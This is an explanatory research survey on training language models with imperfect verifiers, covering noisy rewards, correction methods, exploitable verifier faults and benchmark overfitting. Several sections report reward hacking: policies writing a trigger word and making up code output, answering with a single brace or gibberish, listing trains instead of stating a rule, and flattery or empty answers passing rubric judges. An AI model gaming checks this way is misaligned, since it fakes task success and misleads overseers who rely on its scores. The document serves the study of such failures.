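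In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 of the short Python exercises in MBPP. Each exercise has three tests, and the reward is the share passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts. At flip rates up to 20%, the average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. It was 2.0 points below the clean run at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

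Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns every advantage A into exactly −A, so at a flip rate of f the average is

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A.

At a flip rate of 20%, 60% of the signal remains. If all the attempts in a group are correct, reversing the whole group's rewards makes them all look wrong, but the rewards are still equal, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Flipping the rewards of single attempts can give equally correct attempts different rewards. In a group of eight correct attempts, one false rejection gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. At a flip rate of 10%, more than half of such groups would contain at least one false rejection.

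Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of noise, all at a flip rate of 10%. The table gives the reward at the end of training, scored by the real tests.

| What each flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for a whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test, for a whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests, for one attempt | 86.3% | 83.5% |
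| One test, for one attempt | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Flips that affected single attempts lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Most of these figures come from one or two training runs, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

The evidence for tolerance is weaker than the averages suggest. With only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% flips ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The training also penalised answers without a properly marked block of code, and this penalty was free of noise. Since the untrained model often ran out of space before it finished, some of the improvement must have come from the penalty. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the flips each time a problem came up again, so a problem with a reversed reward in one pass would usually have a correct one in the next, whereas a wrong answer key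 would stay wrong in every pass.

They also tried multiple-choice science questions, where the model improved from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% flips. Each setting had only one run on 198 questions, but the results agree with the others.

### Much larger losses at the same error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each attempt independently, as the random-error model assumes. They used several small models and two sets of mathematics problems.

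| Model and test | Clean rewards | FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 (J = 0.7) | FPR 0.3, FNR 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |

At a J of 0.3, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 27.4 points. The largest loss in the study was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1.

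The fixed length of these runs is part of the explanation. Most used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the training signal is multiplied by exactly J. When J is 0.1, the model gets about a tenth of the usual signal in the same number of steps. More training could make up some of the difference.

Regularisation can make the loss permanent. The runs included a penalty on the KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting policy described in the previous section. Noise weakens the reward but leaves the penalty at full strength, and El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the process then settles at a lower accuracy however long it continues. For the version without the standard deviation, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of success by

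e^(J/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a task with 20% success at the start and a very strong penalty, β = 0.25. A perfect verifier leads to 93% and a verifier with a J of 0.5 to 65%. With β at 0.05, both lead to practically 100%. A weak penalty therefore can't account for a large permanent loss on its own.

The runs also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how much a single update can change the probability of an output. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

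None of this explains why Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing while Qwen3-4B lost half its accuracy. Perhaps the Llama model gained little from training even with clean rewards, so noise could not reduce its accuracy much. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model without noise, its reward peaked at 65.8% and had fallen to 50.5% by the end. Noise may have caused already unstable training to collapse, and a theory based on averages does not account for that kind of instability.

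A model can also seem more tolerant of verifier errors than it is if it has already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, so it had probably seen many of them before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse, much as the theory predicts. Researchers still disagree about how much of the MATH-500 gain comes from memory. But Lv and colleagues used the same benchmark and a related model, so some of the rise to 72% may have little to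 do with the rewards.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, developers can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing so. The backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR),

which is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, an acceptance becomes 1.6 and a rejection −0.4. A correct output then gets 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Those are the true rewards. When J is small, the division makes the corrected rewards very large and training becomes erratic.

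The forward correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies the update from each accepted output by FNR and the update from each rejected output by FNR − 1, here 0.3 and −0.7. These weights average to zero for correct outputs (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0) and to −0.5, which is −J, for wrong ones. Lowering the probability of wrong outputs raises the probability of correct ones, so the policy moves in the right direction.

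To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected outputs to a second checker, the small TinyV model. Suppose the main checker accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 700. TinyV re-examines 70 of these rejections and overturns 5, which implies about 50 false negatives among the 700. If all 300 acceptances are right, the FNR is 50 / (50 + 300), or about 14%. A moving average keeps the estimate current as the policy changes. The method depends on the main checker making few false positives and on TinyV being right when it overturns a rejection. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate will be too high.

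If a correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, applying it before they are standardised has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. In the earlier example with two accepted attempts out of eight, the backward correction changes the rewards to 1.6 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The advantages are then (1.6 − 0.1) / 0.87 = +1.73 and (−0.4 − 0.1) / 0.87 = −0.58, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as advantages, without standardising them within the group. El Mansouri and colleagues keep the division but replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise.

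Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on errors made by a real rule-based checker. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
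| Model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker, with some rejections overturned by TinyV | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| The same, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The correction improves on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points with real reward models.

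It isn't obvious why the corrections help. If errors are random, the uncorrected updates already point the right way on average. The backward correction scales the rewards by 1/J, and the forward one subtracts a constant from them, which has no effect on the average update. The corrections do change the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty and the treatment of groups in which all verdicts agree. Ordinary GRPO ignores these groups, while the forward correction pushes down every output in a fully rejected group. In one of El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. Removing noise can't by itself explain a better result than training with clean rewards, so the correction must also have improved some other part of the training, perhaps by making the reward stronger relative to the penalty.

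### The assumption that fails

A positive J is easy to achieve, and developers can often afford longer training. The weak premise is that errors are independent of what the output contains. Math-Verify, for example, often rejects correct answers because of their spacing or punctuation, as Xin's test showed. During training, an error like that adds a term to the average update that J doesn't include:

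covariance of (verdict, direction of the update), among outputs that are equally correct.

If the verifier rewards some correct outputs more than others, or some wrong outputs more than others, training moves the policy towards whatever the more highly rewarded outputs have in common. Cai and colleagues derive a term for this effect and note that their corrections don't remove it.

In another experiment in the same paper, the FNR depended on the answer's format. It was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, with an FPR of 0.2 throughout, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. The theory predicts learning in both cases, but training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either correction raised it to about 31%, even though the noise violated the corrections' assumptions. The corrections can therefore help outside the random-error model, though this result doesn't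 make them safe in general.

Wrong answer keys are a harder case. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on wrong keys, which Gupta and Joshi explain came from the model's own mistakes. On such a question, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts an error the model already tends to make, so J is below zero for that question even if the average over all questions is well above zero. Accuracy ended 8 to 10 points lower than with clean keys, and when every key was wrong, it was no better than when models were rewarded only for correct formatting. The forward correction failed here even with the true error rates.

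Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the MBPP tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each test would pass. The model recognised over 90% of the passes. The policy's real reward peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real reward reached 86.9%, close to the clean result. These were single runs, and they don't show what the policy learned from the smaller judge. But random errors at a steady positive J would have slowed the improvement and would not be expected to reverse it.

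## Training against errors the agent can learn to trigger

A policy cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random. But if a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word. This false positive is exploitable if the policy already writes the word often enough for training to reinforce it. The false positive rate (FPR) then depends on the policy as well as the verifier, and it can rise from almost zero to almost 100% within one training run.

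### Four outcomes on one arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors of this kind into an otherwise error-free verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could compare the faulty verdicts with the correct ones throughout training.

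They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. Both models started at about 20% correct. The table shows how often each model was right at the first attempt on 500 fresh problems after training.

| What the verifier got wrong | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
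| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of right answers | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formula mark | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

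In a delay, the true score lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. In a plateau, the score rises but levels off well below the ideal run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, here to almost zero. The "delay" label fits only loosely for OLMo with half of its right answers rejected, since it was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

The "python" rule accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training, while the random rule accepted half of them. An auditor who compared the two verifiers before training would have wrongly chosen the "python" rule.

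With the 10% tolerance, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The models then plateaued because almost every attempt earned the full reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. They could still do the sums, though. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" rule solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with a correct verifier. The Qwen model trained with the "python" rule solved 4.0%.

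Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one keyword stalled training and another ruined it

The policies changed the rest of their answers to fit the keyword. With the "Certainly" rule, they opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the arithmetic, mostly correctly. With the "python" rule, they wrote some code and made up its result. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637, but one such output gave −33.054.

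Each keyword therefore brought a habit with it, and the effect on the true score depended on the habit. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over all outputs y in S_t.

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, |S_t| is their number, and A*(y) is the advantage a correct verifier would give output y. C(t) is the average true advantage of outputs with the trigger. Suppose two of four attempts are right, so a correct verifier gives each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, C is −0.33.

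To test the idea, they gave OLMo a series of verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing one particular three-word phrase. They first used 10,240 outputs from the untrained model to estimate how common each phrase was and its conditional advantage. Then they ran a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases. Four of the results were:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
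|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases belong to ordinary worked arithmetic, so rewarding them produced a plateau. Even the rarer one spread, because it appeared alongside correct answers. The last two have almost the same conditional advantage but led to opposite results. "Let me verify" was uncommon, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it. "Reason step by" was twice as common and is also part of the prompt, so the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

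Gupta and Joshi summarise these experiments as showing that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but these four cases don't fit that rule. "To the result" has the largest product, 0.033, yet the true score still reached 68%. With "reason step by", whose product is half that size, the score ended at 2%. The sign of the conditional advantage matters as well as its size, and common phrases with a negative sign are the dangerous ones. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer triggers.

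### A smaller loophole that did more harm

One version of the tolerance rule accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer. With a 10% tolerance and a right answer of 79.637, the two-sided rule accepts anything from 71.7 to 87.6, while a one-sided rule might accept only 79.6 to 87.6, half the range. The one-sided rule makes strictly fewer mistakes, so its initial FPR is lower and its J is higher. But the true score ended lower than with the two-sided rule, especially for OLMo.

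Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. A model that makes small errors is safest aiming for the middle of the accepted range. Under the two-sided rule the middle is the right answer, but under the one-sided rule it is about 83.6, which is 5% too high. A wide loophole centred on the right answer can therefore do less damage than a narrow one to the side of it.

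### False negatives that the models learned to avoid

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a policy can often learn to avoid what triggers them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate started near 100% but fell quickly as the models found ways around the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words in a way that confused the language-detection software. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than usual.

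An English-speaking user would have little use for the Chinese answers, but the arithmetic score doesn't reflect this, and a verifier that checks only the final number would never detect it. The policy can also avoid a verifier's errors only if it has an alternative that passes. If a verifier rejects every right answer in some subject, the policy gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

Two errors in one verifier can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the English rule with the "Certainly" rule and gave the rejection priority when both applied. Under this verifier, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

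### Using a correct verifier some of the time

Because a correct verifier may cost too much to use at every step, Egashira and colleagues alternated between it and the faulty one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into something like a delay. For an error that had caused a collapse, one step in ten slowed the decline only slightly, but one step in two prevented it.

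In most cases the policies kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's FPR still rose to 100%, but they had learned to combine the trigger with correct work. Since the faulty verifier now accepted everything, all the useful training signal came from the correct verifier. A rising FPR is therefore a warning about the verifier, and finding out whether the policy is getting worse still requires measuring the true score.

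### Faults nobody put there on purpose

These errors were artificial, and the arithmetic task is unusually simple. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found an exploitable error in a verifier they had built to be more accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker judged each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model re-examined the answers the checker had rejected. They used this smaller model both in its original form and after training it further to verify answers.

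On a fixed set of such rejected answers, the extra training raised the small model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its TPR from 0.49 to 0.62. In reinforcement learning, however, the original small model gave the better result. The policy's best average score on six test sets was 55.0% with the rules alone, 57.3% with the original small model and 55.6% with the more accurate one. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference because it agreed with people at a kappa of 0.93. After about 450 steps with the more accurate model, the training reward surged, and the reward according to GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish.

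Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Meaningless symbols fooled the further-trained model in 29.5% of cases and the original in 23.6%. Although the original was nearly as vulnerable, the training run that used it as a verifier showed no sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit it. If so, a stronger policy might have succeeded.

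xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, held up better. Symbols fooled its 3-billion-parameter version in 0.2% of cases, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Testing on the fixed set of answers wouldn't have identified it as the better verifier, because general-verifier had the same precision of 0.90 and a higher TPR. But one kind of deceptive answer fooled general-verifier 28.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for xVerify.

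Rule-based checkers can have exploitable faults too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees several trains, learns which go east, and has to state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker applies the answer to the same trains, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. A second checker renames all the trains first, so that a list fails but a real rule still works.

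Gupta and Joshi trained two identical models, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming checker. With the usual checker, a gap between the verifier score and the true score appeared at about step 250 and widened to 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because only the checker differed, this is unusually direct evidence that a model learned to cheat because of a fault the checker already had, rather than one added for the experiment. The evidence comes from a single type of puzzle, though.

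Helff and colleagues also tested finished models from several companies. Together, the models answered with a list instead of a rule 40 times on the ten easier levels of the puzzles and 458 times on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini never did this at its low reasoning setting, but did it 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. In some answers, the list was disguised as a rule.

Rubrics give the policy many small targets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At intervals, they compared the judge's newly credited criteria with the verdicts of a panel of other models.

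| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, medical | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The method requires the panel to be unanimous, so the real shares are probably higher. The weak judge looks quite good by ordinary measures. Gupta and Joshi report an FPR of 10.3% and an FNR of 6.8% on the medical rubrics, for a J of 0.83. These figures are compatible with the table because the FPR is calculated over all the criteria that the answers failed to meet, while the table covers only those on which training had just changed the verdict.

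A rising share of errors in the table doesn't prove that the judge's FPR rose. If genuine improvements run out, errors will make up more of whatever is newly credited, even at a constant FPR. But the errors do seem to have harmed training, since the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

A better judge also can't fix a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the habits policies learn in this kind of training. Gupta and Joshi also report that in some experiments with model judges, the policy ended up submitting empty answers that the judge accepted.

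### Weak tests that did little damage

The strongest contrary evidence comes from ordinary software tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose original tests accept some incorrect programs. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the size of effect that would count as harm.

In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps. In five runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In another five, it came from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 exercises they hadn't trained on, using the larger kind of test suite.

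The weak tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the strong tests. On the new exercises, the models trained with the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set for harm. The weak tests overstated the models' progress on the training exercises but had no measurable effect on their performance on the new ones.

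The false positives didn't grow either. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the strong tests, and in the last quarter 15.2% did, which could easily be chance. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. In the largest recurring group of wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a formula it could repeat.

GRPO is part of the explanation. When a right program and a wrong one both pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. Wrong programs get all the positive advantage only when every passing program in the group is wrong. By the strong tests, this happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. That share could have grown during training, but it stayed steady.

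Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, then ran both for 800 steps, with three runs per set of tests, and again found no growth in false positives. With deepseek-coder, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a rise of 3 to 4 percentage points in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed over the 800 steps. With Llama, it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

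This evidence covers only short programs and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the longer runs reused the same 250 exercises. Zhang claims nothing beyond those conditions. Training also produced an average gain of only about 2 points on the new exercises with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for false positives to reduce. The results are consistent with false positives causing a loss of up to 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

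The leak was also smaller than the strong-test failures suggest. Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed those tests (1,342 of 2,821 in the Qwen runs) were actually wrong, as in the earlier inspection of MBPP samples.

Averages could still hide damage to particular kinds of exercise. Before training, Zhang ran 16 of the model's programs for each exercise through both sets of tests to find which exercises had leaky tests. False positives later made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the leaky training exercises, compared with 2.1% on the rest. On new exercises with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse than the others. This is weak evidence of harm, because Zhang made the comparison only after seeing the data and deepseek-coder showed the opposite.

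### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key affects a single question, as does a gap in one exercise's tests, but the wrong key does more damage because it makes J negative on that question.

Gupta and Joshi report that in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong keys also lowered pass@k below that of the untrained model for every k above 1, so a user with several attempts would have done better with the untrained model.

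Unlike Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues describe the wrong keys as mistakes made by another language model, not by the one being trained. This affects how widely the result applies, because a model is more likely to produce its own mistakes than another model's, and training can reinforce only what the model produces. Not all the keys were wrong, since 16.4% of the answers collected as mistakes turned out to be right.

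### Which errors are harmless in theory

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which reward errors leave the result of training unchanged. A policy gives each output a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit of an output at the rate

probability of the output × (reward of the output − average reward).

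A wrong reward can be harmless if it is still below the average, because training generally makes the output less likely anyway. This can happen with graded scores, but it doesn't apply to false positives from a yes-or-no verifier, since a reward of 1 is never below the average.

An error is also harmless if the policy hardly ever produces the affected output, because an output's influence on training scales with its probability. Shang and colleagues proved that this holds even if training takes every possible output into account rather than a sample. However, the maximum starting probability at which the error stays harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This agrees with the three-type example, where a fault in 1% of outputs stayed unimportant for several rounds but eventually took over.

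Some errors can speed up learning. If a policy often produces mediocre work, a moderate reward for that work can keep the policy from improving for a very long time, so wrongly giving the work a low reward can help. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can similarly hold back a model that is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Such errors help only when the true score has intermediate values, because there is no mediocre work to discourage if every output is either right or wrong.

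The proofs cover a simplified policy that responds to one prompt and learns from exact averages. They explain why some errors don't matter, but they don't give a safe error rate for a real training run.

### When errors grow

A policy has to produce the trigger before it can learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues applied the "python" rule to a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training, and its scores resembled those from training with a correct verifier. They also tried a rule that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths. This rule was hard to exploit, and the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%. It rose most for lengths around 300, close to where answer lengths settle when the verifier is correct.

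Earlier training can teach a model how to trigger a verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Without the worked examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true scores only levelled off.

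The trigger must also be accepted more often than the policy's other outputs. Under GRPO, a type of output tends to become more common while its acceptance rate is above the average for its group. A trigger that works half the time therefore tends to spread if the policy passes 20% of the time, but not if it passes 80% of the time. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule apply to only 80% of the outputs with the word, training slowed a lot but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's score recovered after an early fall. When the rule applied to 50% of them, it did almost no harm.

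By the same reasoning, an agent has the most to gain from triggering false positives when it rarely succeeds honestly. In the study by Helff and colleagues, harder puzzles drew far more lists, which is consistent with this. A verifier that rejects correct work makes the problem worse, as in the three-type example.

Whether one trigger works on many tasks probably matters too. A lone brace could pass as the answer to any mathematics question, so each success made the same output more likely on the next question. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP exercise usually won't pass the tests for another. This seems the best explanation of why Zhang found no growth while Huang and colleagues found a collapse, but the two studies also differed in model size, task and verifier, and no experiment has varied only how many tasks a trigger works on.

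Finally, exploitation takes time to appear. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built eight biases into model judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The biases least related to the task took longest to exploit. If training had stopped after 60 steps, all eight judges would have looked safe.

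## Repeated development against one benchmark

Developers also hill-climb against a benchmark by hand, or have an AI research agent do it. After many rounds, the score can be too high because the chosen version happens to suit the benchmark's particular tasks, which is overfitting, or because it has come to rely on work that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Each fault needs its own check. In this invented example, a team measures the first and last versions of its agent in three ways.

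| Tasks and verdicts | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, benchmark's verifier | 50% | 70% |
| Fresh tasks, benchmark's verifier | 50% | 66% |
| Fresh tasks, independent human labels | 45% | 55% |

The last version loses 4 points on fresh tasks, so 4 points of its gain were overfitting. The verifier overstated the first version by 5 points and the last by 11, so its errors account for another 6 points of the gain. The remaining 10 of the 20 points are real improvement. If the team had collected fresh tasks but kept the same verifier, it would have estimated the real gain at 16 points.

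Some verifier errors, such as a wrong answer key, affect only one task. A gain from that wrong key disappears on fresh tasks, just as a gain from luck does. But if the team writes the new keys the same way as the old ones, about as many will be wrong.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of tasks

Suppose 100 versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 50%, and their results on 200 tasks are independent. The luckiest version will score about 59%. The error from picking the best of k versions on n tasks is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), so it grows slowly with the number of versions.

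Overfitting can grow much faster if each new version uses earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards, where participants submit answers to a test set, see their score and submit again. Say the test set has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who knows nothing about them submits 1,000 random lists of answers. The best list will score about 52.6%. But the participant can also keep the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and take a majority vote on each question. The kept lists are right about 50.6% of the time on average, and voting combines these small advantages. The resulting list scores about 61% on the leaderboard, but would score about 50% on new questions.

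With this attack the error grows as √(k / n), where k is the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt propose a different leaderboard, the Ladder, which limits what participants can learn:

1. It scores each new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a margin η, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

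Whatever strategy a participant uses, the error in the best published score is then at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3).

Going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √k by 32 but raises this bound by only 26%.

The proof limits how much a participant could have learned from the leaderboard. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a participant can make only about 1/η improvements of at least η. Recording which of the k submissions improved the score, and by how much, takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could have led to, so the usual bound for a fixed set of candidates gives an error of about √(bits / n) with n test examples. A larger η reduces this error by revealing fewer bits, but adds error by making the published score coarser. The two errors balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3), apart from slowly growing factors.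 No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

Since η is hard to choose, Blum and Hardt also give a version that counts a submission as an improvement only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference. This version showed only a small bias under the attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the contest site Kaggle. The ranking barely changed, because the teams had hardly overfitted.

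The guarantee holds for each participant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Several research agents that share their results would presumably pose the same problem.

The Ladder also doesn't correct for verifier error. If a new version passes 5% more tasks by exploiting the verifier's errors, the improvement is statistically significant and the Ladder publishes it.

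### How much overfitting happens in practice

Most studies have found far less overfitting than the worst case allows. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that developers who only check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder algorithm.

Researchers have tested this by collecting new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that thousands of papers had reused. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. The models kept their ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result for Kaggle, where rankings on public leaderboards closely predicted rankings on private data.

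Fregonara and colleagues deliberately broke the rule against selecting models on test data. They trained 36,000 small and medium-sized models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, then selected one by its score on the test set and one by its score on separate validation data. Selecting on the test set inflated the scores, but in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it gave no advantage, nearly always because both methods chose the same model. In 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set.

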